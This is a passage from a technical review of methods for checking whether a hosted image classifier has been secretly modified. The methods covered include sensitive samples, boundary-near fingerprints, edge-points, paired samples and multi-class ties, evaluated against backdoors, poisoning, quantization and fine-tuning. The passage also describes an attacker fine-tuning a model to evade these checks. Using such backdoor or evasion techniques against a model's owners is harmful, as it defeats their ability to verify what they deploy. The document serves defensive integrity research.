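| 0.01 | 459 | 662 | 838 |

Tolerating one disagreement requires about 50% more queries, and tolerating two nearly doubles the total. At p = 0.5, the extra queries are worthwhile if innocent flips are uncommon. With q = 1.76%, the chance of a false alarm falls from 12% with seven queries and no tolerated disagreements to 1.5% with eleven queries and one tolerated, and to 0.2% with fourteen queries and two tolerated. With q = 18.14%, eleven queries and one tolerated disagreement still give a false alarm 62% of the time, so the owner would do better to replace the samples.

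These figures again assume that labels flip independently, which is doubtful when the hardware changes. Moving a model from CPUs to GPUs changes the rounding for every sample at once, so several labels may flip together. Tolerance also changes how to interpret a disagreement. With t = 0, one changed label proves the model was modified if all three premises hold. With t = 1, the owner must weigh probabilities instead, and a modification that flips exactly one of the chosen samples always passes.

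The owner can often save queries by resending an image a few times only when its label disagrees with the original model's. If the label switches back and forth, unstable arithmetic is a likely explanation. A label that stays changed is harder to interpret, because it could come from a modified model or from a different CPU that rounds the same way every time. The owner can then run the original model on the provider's type of hardware, if the provider will disclose it, and see whether the changed label appears there too.

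## Inputs whose outputs respond to small changes in the weights

To find sensitive samples, He and colleagues estimate how much a classifier's output changes when its weights change slightly, and look for the images with the largest change. They proposed the method in 2018 and revised it in 2019.

### From a weight change to a search objective

Let f(W, x) be the list of r class probabilities that a classifier with weights W returns for an image x. An attacker adds an unknown change Δw to the weights. The ideal test image maximises

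‖f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x)‖²,

which is the squared change in each class's probability, added up over all classes. The owner can't calculate this without knowing Δw.

He and colleagues get around the problem with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent. If gᵢ is the gradient of output i with respect to the weights, then

fᵢ(W + Δw, x) ≈ fᵢ(W, x) + gᵢ · Δw,

where gᵢ · Δw multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's change and adds up the products. The error shrinks with the square of the change, so halving Δw cuts it to about a quarter. Output i therefore moves by about gᵢ · Δw. He and colleagues treat the square of this movement as proportional to ‖gᵢ‖², the squared length of the gradient, which the owner can calculate. Adding up the outputs gives the sensitivity

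S(x) = ‖g₁‖² + … + ‖gᵣ‖² = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²_F.

The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix here has one entry for each pair of an output and a weight.

The proportionality holds only on average. If the entries of Δw are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the average of (gᵢ · Δw)² is σ²‖gᵢ‖², and S ranks images correctly. For a particular modification, the direction of the weight change matters too. With a gradient of (3, 4), a weight change of (0.03, 0.04) moves the output by 0.25, while the equally large change (0.04, −0.03) doesn't move it at all. Retraining a model to recognise a trigger pushes many weights towards the same wrong answer, so an attacker's changes aren't random. S is a reasonable choice for an owner who knows nothing about the attack, but a high value doesn't guarantee that the output will change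 under a particular attack.

### The search

The search starts from an ordinary image v₀ and uses projected gradient ascent. Each step calculates how S would change with each pixel, adjusts the pixels slightly to raise S, and resets any pixel outside the range 0 to 255 to the nearest permitted value (the "projection"). He and colleagues stop after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the image's distance from v₀ exceeds a limit ε. In the 2018 version, they found it better to measure this distance relative to the original image, as ‖v − v₀‖ / ‖v₀‖, because the same change is less conspicuous in an image with higher pixel values. Generating one sample took an average of 3.2 seconds on a single GPU.

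When He and colleagues removed the limit ε, the sensitivity S rose steeply and then levelled off, while the face in the picture picked up more and more artefacts. With the limit, the faces have only mild marks. He and colleagues also tried simpler ways of altering the photographs: adding noise, rotating and distorting them. All three methods detected the backdoored face model more often than untouched photographs did but less often than sensitive samples, even though these methods altered the pictures more than the sensitive samples did.

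Calculating S for every weight in a large network would take a lot of computation, so He and colleagues include only the last layer's weights in W. They argue that every existing attack has to modify that layer and that the output is most sensitive to it.

### Choosing samples that activate different neurons

A high S doesn't remove the problem of inactive neurons, whose weights an image can't test. If a weight w carries the output α of one neuron into the next layer, where it contributes to a sum u, the chain rule gives

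∂f/∂w = (∂f/∂u) · α,

which is zero when the neuron is inactive (α = 0).

He and colleagues choose samples that together activate many neurons, using a procedure called Maximum Active-Neuron Cover (MANC). They generate 500 sensitive samples (100 in the 2018 version) and record which neurons each one activates. They first keep the sample that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this greedy procedure is guaranteed by a standard result to cover at least 63% as many neurons as the best set of the same size.

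On the face-recognition network, ten samples chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. The other 800 were inactive for all ten samples, so the test would miss small changes to their outgoing weights.

### Four modified classifiers

He and colleagues tested a backdoored VGG-Face, two poisoned versions of a seven-layer traffic-sign classifier, and a compressed seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, using only top-1 labels and averaging over 10,000 repetitions. The compression was 8-bit quantization followed by retraining to preserve accuracy, which fell only from 87.59% to 86.94%. The table gives the share of trials in which the test missed the modification. The fifth column is the square of the third, which is the miss rate for two samples if their misses were independent.

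| Classifier | Modification | 1 sample | 2 samples | 2 if independent | 3 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Backdoor | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.35% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Traffic signs | Stop signs misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 1.50% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Traffic signs | Stop signs misread as 100 km/h | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Compression to 8 bits | 48.93% | 15.56% | 23.9% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

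The advantage over independent misses extends beyond compression and is largest for the first poisoned classifier, where the miss rate was nearly 40 times lower. A larger pool of candidates may also help. Eight samples missed the compression in 0.13% of trials with 100 candidates and in 0.04% with 500.

He et al. also counted how many images are needed to reduce the miss rate to a chosen level. These are their results for a miss rate of one in 100 million.

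| Modification | Ordinary images | Sensitive samples, picked at random | Sensitive samples, picked by MANC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 74 | 10 | 4 |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 332 | 14 | 4 |
| Stop signs misread as 100 km/h | 309 | 11 | 3 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 502 | 78 | 31 |

Crafting the images accounts for most of the reduction in queries, and MANC then cuts the number by a further factor of 2.5 to 4. The often-quoted figure of 103 times fewer queries is the third row's 309 divided by 3. The exact ratio is unreliable because it comes from 100 million repetitions, in which a miss rate of one in 100 million means about one miss. For a miss rate of one in 100, detecting the same attack took 77 ordinary images or two sensitive samples, a factor of 38.5.

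The number of ordinary images needed to detect each modification also shows how large the modification was. Detecting the backdoor with a miss rate of one in 100 million took 74 images, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 22% if the samples are independent. The backdoor therefore changed the classifier's answer for roughly one ordinary face in five, so it is a poor test of how well the method finds subtle changes. The two poisoned classifiers, with flip rates of 5% to 6%, and the compressed one, at 3.6%, are harder cases.

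He and colleagues tested changes with no particular purpose by adding random noise to a fraction of the weights in a one-layer face classifier for 40 people. When they changed 1% of the weights, the test detected more than 95% of the altered models. However, the noise had a standard deviation of one, which would be large compared with the weights of most trained networks, and a one-layer model is much simpler than the classifiers that companies deploy. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the test would detect small random changes to a deep network.

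In another experiment, an attacker who knew the method generated sensitive samples from the original model and fine-tuned the modified model on them, hoping that the owner's samples would no longer reveal the modification. Instead, the single-sample miss rate fell from 12.26% to 4.82% for one poisoned model and from 2.20% to 0.02% for the other, because the extra training moved the weights further from the original. The attacker's samples were different from the owner's.

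### Probabilities, rankings and labels

The search maximises the movement of probabilities, which a label alone may not show. In the 2018 version of the experiments, a single sample detected the compressed classifier with these frequencies:

| Output compared | Detection with one sample |
|---|---|
| Top-1 label | 50.29% |
| Highest probability, to two decimals | 49.79% |
| All probabilities, to one decimal | 54.07% |
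| All probabilities, to two decimals | 71.21% |
| Three highest-ranked labels, in order | 100% |

The ranking probably does so well because it depends on which of two small numbers is larger. If the second and third classes have probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0003, a tiny change can swap their order, even though both still round to 0.00. Rounding also explains the weak result for the highest probability. He and colleagues report that the compressed model's highest probability usually rounded to 100%.

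With two samples, the detection rate was 69.92% using the highest probability and 84.68% using the label. The probability comparison must have ignored the label, since an owner who checks both can't detect less than one who checks the label alone. For the first poisoned traffic-sign classifier, returning probabilities raised single-sample detection only from 87.68% to 88.76%, while returning three labels raised it to 100%. This favors a short ranking of labels when the owner can choose the interface.

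An image can have a high S and still be unlikely to change its label. The compressed classifier shows this most clearly. Rounding each weight to 8 bits is a small change, so the Taylor expansion should estimate the change in output more accurately here than for a retrained model. Yet a single sample missed this modification about half the time. Even an accurate estimate doesn't help the owner if the output moves too little to change the label.

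### What a high sensitivity means in the last layer

S has a simple form because W contains only the last layer's weights. The derivation below is not in the papers by He and colleagues, but it uses only the definition of S.

The last layer receives an activation vector a, which lists the outputs of the neurons in the layer before it. For class k it computes the logit

zₖ = wₖ · a + bₖ,

where wₖ holds the weights for that class and bₖ is a constant called the bias. The vector a depends on the image and the earlier layers, but not on wₖ. Raising the j-th weight of class k by a small amount raises zₖ by aⱼ times that amount and leaves the other logits alone. The gradient of zₖ is therefore a itself. If f returned logits, the sensitivity would be

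S = r‖a‖²,

with r added if W includes the biases. A search that maximised this would look for images that activate the neurons before the last layer as strongly as possible.

Stronger activation doesn't make the label easier to change. Ignoring biases, multiplying a by a positive number c multiplies every logit by c, both in the original model and in one with a modified last layer, so each model's top class stays the same. Suppose the weights are (2, 1) for "stop" and (1, 2) for "yield", and an image has a = (3, 1), which gives logits of 7 and 5. If an attacker raises the first "yield" weight by 0.5, the "yield" logit rises to 6.5 and the label stays "stop". Doubling a quadruples S and doubles the change in the "yield" logit from 1.5 to 3, but "stop" still leads by 14 to 13.

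He and colleagues define the output as probabilities, which changes the result considerably. Take two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p. Raising the first logit by a small amount raises p at the rate p(1 − p), and raising the second lowers it at the same rate. Each output thus has the gradient p(1 − p)a for one class's weights and −p(1 − p)a for the other's, or the reverse. That makes four pieces of equal length, so

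S = 4p²(1 − p)²‖a‖².

The sensitivity S is 0.25‖a‖² for a tied image (p = 0.5) and about 0.00039‖a‖² for a confident one (p = 0.99), roughly 640 times smaller. The confident image would need an activation vector a about 25 times as long to match the tied image's sensitivity. Maximising S therefore moves images towards the decision boundary, although the formula has no explicit term for the boundary. This probably explains much of the method's success with top-1 labels.

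The pull is incomplete because of the factor ‖a‖². If the search could change only the length of one image's activation vector, and not its direction, last-layer changes would affect the label in the same way at every length (again ignoring biases). S would still vary with length, peaking where the leading class has a probability of about 82%. Favoring that length doesn't help an owner who sees only labels.

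The effect of ‖a‖² may be visible in the published samples for the one-layer face classifier. In a one-layer model, a is the image itself, so brighter pixels mean a higher S, and the generated faces were brighter than the originals. He and colleagues attribute the brightness to many pixels reaching the maximum of 255, and the formula may explain why the search raised them that far.

Small differences in the implementation of S can also matter. Hoque and colleagues describe the method as maximising the gradient of a statistic built from log-probabilities. In the simplest version, with log p and log(1 − p) as the two outputs, the factor 4p²(1 − p)² becomes 2p² + 2(1 − p)². This equals 1 at a tie and 1.96 at p = 0.99, so the search would favour confident images. That might partly explain why they measured an average flip rate of only 12.99% with adapted versions of the released code, against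 7.09% for ordinary images.

### Changes outside the last layer

The attacks that He and colleagues studied all modify the last layer, but an attacker could instead freeze that layer and retrain the earlier ones, or flip a few bits elsewhere in the network. A sensitive sample might still detect these changes, because they alter the activation vector from a to a + Δa and shift each logit by wₖ · Δa. But S contains no information about Δa. A long activation vector amplifies only changes in the last layer, whereas the output for an image close to a tie between classes can respond to changes in any layer.

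The approximation is also less reliable for earlier layers. Logits are linear in the last layer's weights, so the Taylor expansion has no error there until softmax turns them into probabilities. In earlier layers, a weight change can switch a neuron from inactive to active. The gradient at the original weights doesn't capture this switch, and MANC helps only if another sample has already activated the neuron. An owner could include every layer in W, which would take more computation per sample, but the test would still measure how much the outputs move rather than whether the label changes.

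Later work on interfaces that return only top-1 labels, including IBSF by Bai and colleagues, began searching for the decision boundary directly. In their 2025 paper introducing *SDBF*, Bai and colleagues judged boundary-based methods clearly better at detecting modifications than gradient-based ones.

### Constraint solvers instead of gradients

*Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) objects to the search itself, on the grounds that gradient ascent needs a suitable starting image and a convex set of permitted images (one that contains the straight line between any two of its members). Without convexity, according to the paper, the search may settle on a poor sample or fail to converge. He and colleagues' pixel limits are convex, but S can have many separate peaks, so the starting image still matters. The convexity requirement becomes an obstacle when the owner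 adds other conditions, such as requiring the original model to label the image "speed limit".

Docena and colleagues use a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of equations and inequalities. The owner specifies the network, the permitted changes to the image and the desired response to changes in the weights, and the solver looks for an image that fits. It needs no derivatives, and it accepts any image whose output responds strongly enough instead of looking for the most sensitive one.

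Ideally, the solver would find an image on which every modified network answers differently. That is too hard to solve, so they describe one typical attack. A backdoor tends to raise a few of the weights leading to the attacker's chosen class and to lower others in compensation. They assume that 30% of the last-layer weights rise by 0.05 to 0.25 and that the rest stay the same or fall. If δ is the list of these changes, the logit of the chosen class moves by δ · a, and they require

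δ · a ≥ 1.

Unlike S, this condition accounts for the direction of the weight change. But the owner has to guess the type of attack and the class it targets, and must write new conditions for each type.

One test of the idea used a small network that distinguishes speed-limit signs from stop signs in greyscale images of 14 by 14 pixels. The network has 6,751 weights and biases and made no errors on its validation images. The search began with a speed-limit sign to which the network gave a 0.8% probability of being a stop sign. Raising the "stop" logit by 1 would raise this probability to 2.1%, an increase just over the chosen alarm threshold of one percentage point. The solver found a sample in 71 seconds, and the backdoored network's output for it differed from the original's by 7.44 percentage points.

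The researchers use a threshold because they reject the claim that a test can guarantee zero false alarms, since rounding differs between machines. To imitate a harmless difference, they compared the network with its weights stored in 16 bits and in 32 bits. The sample's probability moved by 0.0007 percentage points, about 10,000 times less than the 7.44-point shift under the attack. A threshold of one point separates the two, provided that the service returns probabilities. If it returns only labels, a shift of 7.44 points goes unnoticed unless the original probability was within that distance of 50%.

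ReLUs are hard for solvers because each one either passes its input on or returns zero, so sixty neurons give 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸. Without further help, the solver found samples for only two of six networks. Docena and colleagues therefore run the training images through the network and count how often each neuron is active. They first fix every neuron in its more common state, which makes the problem much easier. If the solver finds no sample, they free the neurons one at a time, starting with the one whose state was least predictable, and run the solver again after each change.

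With this procedure and a limit of 20 seconds per attempt, the solver found samples for five of the six networks in 36 to 264 seconds. The procedure would eventually consider every combination if each attempt could finish, but the time limit removes that guarantee. The attacks shifted the probabilities by 2.5 to 98.6 percentage points. For two networks, the shift exceeded 80 points. Because the original model had to label the sample a speed limit, a shift that large means the label changed too.

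These results aren't comparable with the miss rates He and colleagues report, because Docena and colleagues tried one sample against one attacked version of each network. Scale is the larger problem. The biggest network they could handle had 15,101 weights and biases, while VGG-16 has about 9,000 times as many, and the solver ran out of resources on a network with 25,051. They suggested combining their procedure with Reluplex, a solver designed for ReLU networks, but left that for future work.

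## Inputs close to the boundary between two classes

An owner who sees only top-1 labels can detect a modification only if it moves the decision boundary across a fingerprint sample. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore looked for inputs close to the boundary, and several later groups did the same.

### Why a nearby sample changes its label

The argument has three premises: a modification moves the decision boundary, the boundary moves in the region where the samples lie, and it moves far enough and in the right direction to cross them.

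For example, a classifier that takes a single number x might compute the score 2x − 1 and output A if the score is positive and B if it is negative, so its boundary is at x = 0.5. If an attacker changes the constant from −1 to −1.1, the boundary moves to 0.55.

| Input x | Original score | Original label | Modified score | Modified label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | −0.04 | B | −0.14 | B |
| 0.52 | 0.04 | A | −0.06 | B |
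| 0.60 | 0.20 | A | 0.10 | A |

Only the sample at 0.52 flips. The one at 0.60 is too far from the boundary, and the boundary moved away from the one at 0.48. If the attacker had changed the constant to −0.9, the boundary would have moved to 0.45, and 0.48 would have flipped instead of 0.52. An owner who sends both 0.48 and 0.52 detects any movement of more than 0.02 in either direction.

Most modifications alter the boundary, but not all do. For example, changing the score to 2.2x − 1.1 leaves the boundary at 0.5. Bai and colleagues' claim that tampering inevitably alters the boundary is therefore too strong.

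The premise about location is harder to defend, because a modification can move one part of the boundary and leave another almost unchanged. In an image classifier, the boundary is a surface in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Someone who retrains a classifier to misread stop signs mainly moves the boundary around stop signs, so the classifier's output may not change for a sample that lies between two speed-limit classes. Bai and colleagues nevertheless assume that the boundary near a sample is equally likely to move in any direction.

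How easily a change to the model flips an image's label depends on the top class's lead over the runner-up, measured in logits. If the lead is 2x − 1 for an input x, the boundary is at x = 0.5 and the lead at x = 0.52 is 0.04, so a change of −0.1 in the lead flips the label. If the lead is 20x − 10, the boundary is still at 0.5, but the lead at 0.52 is 0.4, and the same change does not flip the label. An image can therefore be close to the boundary in pixel values and still be hard to flip.

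### Four ways to choose samples

In their TamperNN experiments, Le Merrer and Trédan compared four kinds of sample that differ in how much the owner must know about the original model.

| Sample | How the owner gets it | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test image | Picks it at random from the test set | Some ordinary images |
| Random corner image | Sets every pixel at random to black or white | The image format |
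| Weight-noise image | Picks a test image whose label changes when noise is added to the weights | The original weights |
| Barely successful adversarial example | Alters a test image just enough to change its label | The original weights and architecture |

Test images are the baseline. If each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, all possible images of 28 by 28 pixels form a cube with 784 dimensions. Corner images are the corners of this cube, where every pixel is either 0 or 1. Testers use them because the model is trained to be accurate on ordinary images and a careful attacker tries to preserve that accuracy, which keeps the boundary in place near those images but lets it move elsewhere. However, corner images look like television static, so a provider could easily pick them out of normal traffic.

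To find weight-noise images, the owner simulates an attack by adding a random number between −ε and ε to every weight in the model. The owner classifies the whole test set before and after this change and keeps the images whose labels differ. Le Merrer and Trédan chose ε so that slightly more than 100 of 10,000 test images changed labels. Because the owner selects these images without altering them, they look like ordinary test images.

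The adversarial examples come from the fast gradient sign method, which replaces an image x with

x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the classifier's error on the image. Every pixel moves by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the error. An attacker would choose a large ε, and 0.25 is enough to make a classifier misread 97.5% of the test digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Le Merrer and Trédan instead start low and raise ε until they have enough samples. They stopped at 0.04, 0.08 and 0.14 for their three networks, with at least 200 successes each. A value of 0.04 is about ten of the 256 brightness levels. Images that needed all of it end up just past the boundary, while images that would have flipped with less end up further beyond it than necessary.

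### Tests on handwritten digits

The three networks were a fully connected one, a convolutional one and a recurrent one, which processes an image as a sequence. They had between about 200,000 and 710,000 weights and were 98.5% to 99.3% accurate on MNIST. Le Merrer and Trédan applied to them 8-bit quantization, fine-tuning, an ownership watermark and flooring, which sets all weights below a threshold to zero. They chose flooring thresholds that lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Each test used 100 samples, and they ran it ten times.

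Fewer than 2% of test images changed label under any of these modifications. Quantizing the fully connected or the recurrent network changed none of the 100.

Adversarial examples did best on average. On the recurrent network, 79.1% of them flipped after flooring and 86% after watermarking. A 99% chance of detection takes three queries at a flip rate of 79.1% and 228 at 2%. Corner images came second. Weight-noise images were less consistent and had the lowest flip rates of the three crafted kinds overall. On the fully connected network, about half of them flipped after fine-tuning and 38.5% after flooring, but they did particularly badly on the recurrent network. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that the recurrent network is more stable because it trains for 900 rounds, while the others train for 10.

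The 86% comes from an unusually favourable case. To insert the watermark, Le Merrer and Trédan retrained the network to give adversarial examples their original labels. This pushes the boundary outwards past those examples, which changes the label of a sample lying just beyond its old position. A modification that moved the boundary inwards would not change that sample's label.

The backdoor test used a separate convolutional network that was 93.97% accurate, and compared only corner images with test images. Each of the two versions of the backdoor changed the labels of about 45% of corner images and about 5% of test images. By the usual formula, ten corner images would detect the backdoor 99.8% of the time, and ten test images 42% of the time. Accuracy fell by at most 0.57 points even though about 5% of test images changed label, so most of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced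 one wrong label with another.

### Weak modifications and larger networks

Le Merrer and Trédan floored the fully connected network with thresholds rising from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001 to see how small a change the samples could detect. At 0.004, accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points, a net loss of two correct answers in 10,000, so at least two test images must have changed label. But none of the owner's random test images or the weight-noise images did.

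For slightly stronger flooring, between 0.01% and 0.5% of test images flipped, compared with 1% to 10% of weight-noise images. At the low end of both ranges, a 99% chance of detection would require 459 weight-noise images or about 46,000 test images, which is more than the whole test set. At the high end, it would require 44 weight-noise images or 919 test images.

The tests on five large networks also used only the same two kinds of sample. The networks were VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121, which have between 4 million and 144 million weights. Le Merrer and Trédan drew on 10,000 face photographs, used 100 samples per test and averaged three runs. The networks had not learned the people in the photographs as classes, so no answer was correct, but a fingerprint test needs only a repeatable answer. With a flooring threshold of 0.00001, no sample of either kind flipped on any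 network. At the next threshold, only weight-noise images flipped. At higher thresholds both kinds flipped, but weight-noise images did so more often, by a factor of up to 15.

These results show that selecting images helps on large networks too, but flooring was the only modification tested. Flooring makes small changes to many weights at once, much like the random noise used to select the images, so this method is better suited to detecting flooring than a change to a handful of weights. Le Merrer and Trédan did not try adversarial examples on the large networks, although those examples had done best on digits.

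### Searching without gradients

The search for an adversarial example follows a gradient from one starting image, so the result depends on where it begins. Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues tried a broader search in *Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization* (2019) and again in *Verification of integrity of deployed deep learning models using Bayesian Optimization* (2022). Like He and colleagues, they look for an image on which the original and modified models' predictions differ as much as possible, but they search without gradients. They do not aim directly at the boundary.

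The search has two parts:

- **Compression.** A variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, learns to turn each training image into a short list of numbers and to turn such a list back into an image. The search can then vary a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels.
- **Bayesian optimization.** The program scores a few candidate images and fits a statistical model that predicts the score of untried candidates and how uncertain each prediction is. It scores the most promising candidate, updates the predictions and repeats.

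A candidate can be promising because its predicted score is high or very uncertain. The search therefore tries distant regions as well as the area around its best result, which makes it less likely to stop at a minor peak. Images rebuilt by the autoencoder should also resemble the training data. However, the search can find only images that the autoencoder can produce, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may rarely produce one very close to a boundary.

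The owner needs the original model and its training data. Kuttichira and colleagues list two threats, alteration during upload and lossy compression by the provider, and their published code adds trojan and poisoning attacks. The code compares the detection rates of a random training image, a VerIDeep sample and a sample from their own search. They say a single one of their samples can detect a compromised model without many queries. But neither the 2019 abstract nor the code's description gives a detection rate or lists the attacks compared, so they aren't enough to rank the method against the others.

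### AID and its edge-points

Aramoon, Chen and Qu (2021) call the fingerprint samples in *AID* edge-points. They report that at most four edge-points, using only top-1 labels, detected eight kinds of integrity breach, including backdoor, poisoning and compression attacks, with no false alarms.

By Bai and colleagues' account, AID reduces the variance of the logits,

(1/C) Σ (zₖ − z̄)²,

where C is the number of classes, zₖ the logit of class k and z̄ the average logit. The variance is zero when all classes tie, so AID aims for more than a boundary between two classes. It is an indirect way to get the top two close together. Logits of 3.00, 2.99 and −3.00 have a variance of about 8, and logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 have a variance of about 0.03. AID would prefer the second image, although the first has a lead of only 0.01 and is easier to flip.

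*Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* says that AID has a second aim, to activate as many neurons as possible. Counting active neurons requires access to the network's internals, which is hard to reconcile with Aramoon's descriptions of the method. His thesis, *Intellectual Property Protection* (2022), presents AID as a tool for buyers of commercial models and says that it needs no access to the models' parameters, and his website says that it can work with restricted black-box access. The accounts would agree if an owner crafted the edge-points with full access and a buyer then used them without it, but Aramoon's descriptions don't separate the two stages.

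If samples flip independently, four are enough for 99% detection when each has a flip rate of at least 68%. Gao, Tang and colleagues reran AID for *Fragile Model Watermark* and measured lower rates. In backdoored networks, 61.6% of AID samples flipped on CIFAR-10, 47.8% on a 43-class traffic-sign dataset and 29.3% on a 102-class flower dataset. At those rates, four independent samples would detect the backdoor 98%, 93% and 75% of the time. The researchers were proposing a rival method, and their networks and settings may differ from the original ones, but their results suggest that four samples will not always be enough.

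### Samples in pairs

Gao, Tang and colleagues place one sample on each side of a boundary, like 0.48 and 0.52 in the one-dimensional example. Crafting a pair takes three stages and requires the original model's logits and its gradients with respect to the pixels.

1. They add a layer that turns the N logits into two scores. A secret key, different for each customer, determines the layer's weights, so that a leaked sample is of little use against other customers.
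2. Starting from random pixels, they adjust an image until the two scores are nearly equal, while also making the logits as large as possible.
3. They move the image towards the other side in tiny steps, using the fast gradient sign method. When the label changes, they keep the image from just before the change and the one from just after it.

The extra layer is used because many logits are hard to equalize at once. After 1,000 rounds of trying to equalize them directly, the spread of the logits divided by their average was 0.07 for 10 classes, 4.46 for 43 and 41.95 for 102. Logits can be negative, and an average near zero inflates this ratio, so the figure for 102 classes may overstate the difficulty.

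Large logits are meant to indicate strongly activated neurons. Strong activation makes a label easier to change here because the search also holds the lead close to zero. If two images both have a lead of 0.01 and one activates the neurons twice as strongly, the same change to the last layer's weights moves that image's lead twice as far.

The extra layer limits black-box testing because someone has to apply it to all N logits of the deployed model, and an owner who receives only the service's own top-1 label can't do that. A tie between the two scores also doesn't imply a tie between two of the original classes. Suppose the logits are 5, 1 and 0, and the difference between the two scores is z₁ − 5z₂. That difference is zero, but the first class leads by 4, so a small change in the logits wouldn't change the ordinary label.

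#### Results for backdoors and fine-tuning

Gao, Tang and colleagues tested 150 pairs on each of three networks: a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, a VGG16 for traffic signs and a ResNet152 for flowers. They planted a backdoor in each network by training it on ten marked images along with normal ones. The table shows how often the samples revealed the backdoor. DBFW is the method by Yin and colleagues that evens out probabilities.

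| Images | One ordinary image | One AID sample | Two AID samples | Two DBFW samples | One pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86% | 61.59% | 85.40% | 86.13% | 99.59% |
| Traffic signs | 0.00% | 47.80% | 74.93% | 73.66% | 92.61% |
| Flowers | 3.20% | 29.27% | 48.47% | 47.60% | 99.20% |

The fair comparison is between the last three columns, since a pair uses two queries. Gao, Tang and colleagues say they added the two-score layer to every model when they compared crafting times, but they don't say whether they did so for the detection tests.

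Geometry predicts much of the gain. A sample almost exactly on a boundary flips only if the boundary moves in one direction, so its flip rate should be about 50%. Two such samples, chosen independently, should detect 75% of movements, and a pair on opposite sides of the boundary should detect nearly all of them. The fine-tuning results for traffic signs fit these predictions closely. Across learning rates (the factor that scales each weight update) from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³, single DBFW samples flipped 47% to 48% of the time, and two together detected the change 72% to 76% of the time. At learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and above, opposite-side pairs detected it 94% to 100% of the time.

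At the lowest learning rate used for the traffic-sign network, 10⁻⁸, pairs detected only 51% of changes to the network, while two AID samples detected 76%. This is probably because the two images in each pair were too far apart. The final steps for this network were 0.0001 per pixel, a hundred times larger than for the other two, so the boundary could move very slightly and still lie between the two images. With the smaller steps, pairs detected 78% of changes on CIFAR-10 and 74% on flowers even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁹, where the classification of ordinary images did not change.

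These last detections may not reflect changed weights. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.01 are about 10⁻⁹ apart, so rounding would erase many updates at such a learning rate. ResNets also usually store running averages of their activations, which training can update at any learning rate, and these updates may account for some of the detections.

#### Pruning and quantization

Pairs also kept a high detection rate when Gao, Tang and colleagues pruned as little as 0.1% of a network, but the rate was lower when they quantized a network to 8 bits.

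| Images | One sample from a pair | Full pair | Two AID samples | Two DBFW samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.33% | 44.67% | 64.00% | 54.67% |
| Traffic signs | 62.00% | 79.33% | 83.33% | 82.00% |
| Flowers | 47.33% | 49.33% | 50.67% | 64.00% |

Gao, Tang and colleagues suggest that the rival samples do better here because they are independent of each other, while the two images in a pair are closely related. This could explain why a second AID sample helps so much, but not why 55% of the CIFAR-10 pairs missed the change. The two images in a pair have different labels but differ by only about a millionth per pixel, so both labels can stay the same only if the quantized network's boundary still passes between them. Quantization should move the boundary far more than fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁹, which the pairs usually detected. Either the quantization test worked differently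 from the others, or the explanation for why pairs work is incomplete.

#### Crafting time and image precision

Crafting pairs is fairly quick. A thousand rounds for 150 samples took 14 seconds on ResNet18 and 185 seconds on ResNet152, compared with 24 and 430 seconds for AID. The search could run for up to 10,000 rounds, which would take about half an hour on ResNet152, and the final crossing added less than a minute.

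The pairs are harder to use through an ordinary image interface. Neighbouring brightness levels in a standard 8-bit image file are about 0.004 apart, nearly 4,000 times the final step on the ResNets. Saving a pair as PNG files would almost always produce two identical pictures, which an unmodified classifier can't label differently. The owner therefore needs an interface that accepts unrounded pixel values. Even then, a gap of one millionth is smaller than some of the regions in which Möller and colleagues found that two CPU libraries disagree about the same model, and far smaller than the largest regions they found between a CPU and a GPU. Gao, Tang and colleagues ran their experiments on a single computer with one GPU, so their detection rates do not measure how often a pair would raise a false alarm after an honest provider moved the model to different hardware.

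## Inputs where several classes tie

A test that uses a single image on the boundary between two classes misses about half of all small boundary movements, so Gao, Tang and colleagues send pairs of images. In Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting (IBSF), Bai and colleagues use single images at which several classes tie. Its 2025 successor, Steep-Decision-Boundary Fingerprinting (SDBF), also requires the classifier's output to change quickly near the tie.

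### Why a tie between more classes flips more often

Suppose K classes have almost equal logits for an image and all other logits are much lower. A modification shifts each of the K logits, and the class whose logit rises most becomes the predicted class. If each of the K logits is equally likely to rise most, the label stays the same with probability 1/K, so the flip rate is 1 − 1/K.

| Classes tied (K) | Flip rate | Independent samples for 99% detection |
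|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 7 |
| 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 5 | 80% | 3 |
| 10 | 90% | 2 |
| 100 | 99% | 1 |

These rates hold only when all K classes have nearly equal logits. If an image has logits of 3.00, 2.99 and 2.50, a modification that moves each logit by at most 0.1 can change the prediction to the second class but not to the third, so the image behaves like an ordinary two-class sample.

The logits also have to move by different amounts, since a modification that raises all of them equally doesn't change the label. Similar classes cause a milder form of this problem. If a modification to the earlier layers changes the last layer's input by Δa, the difference between the logits of classes i and j changes by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · Δa, which is small when the weight vectors wᵢ and wⱼ are similar. A modification that would change the order of a dog class and a lorry class may therefore leave two dog breeds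 in the same order.

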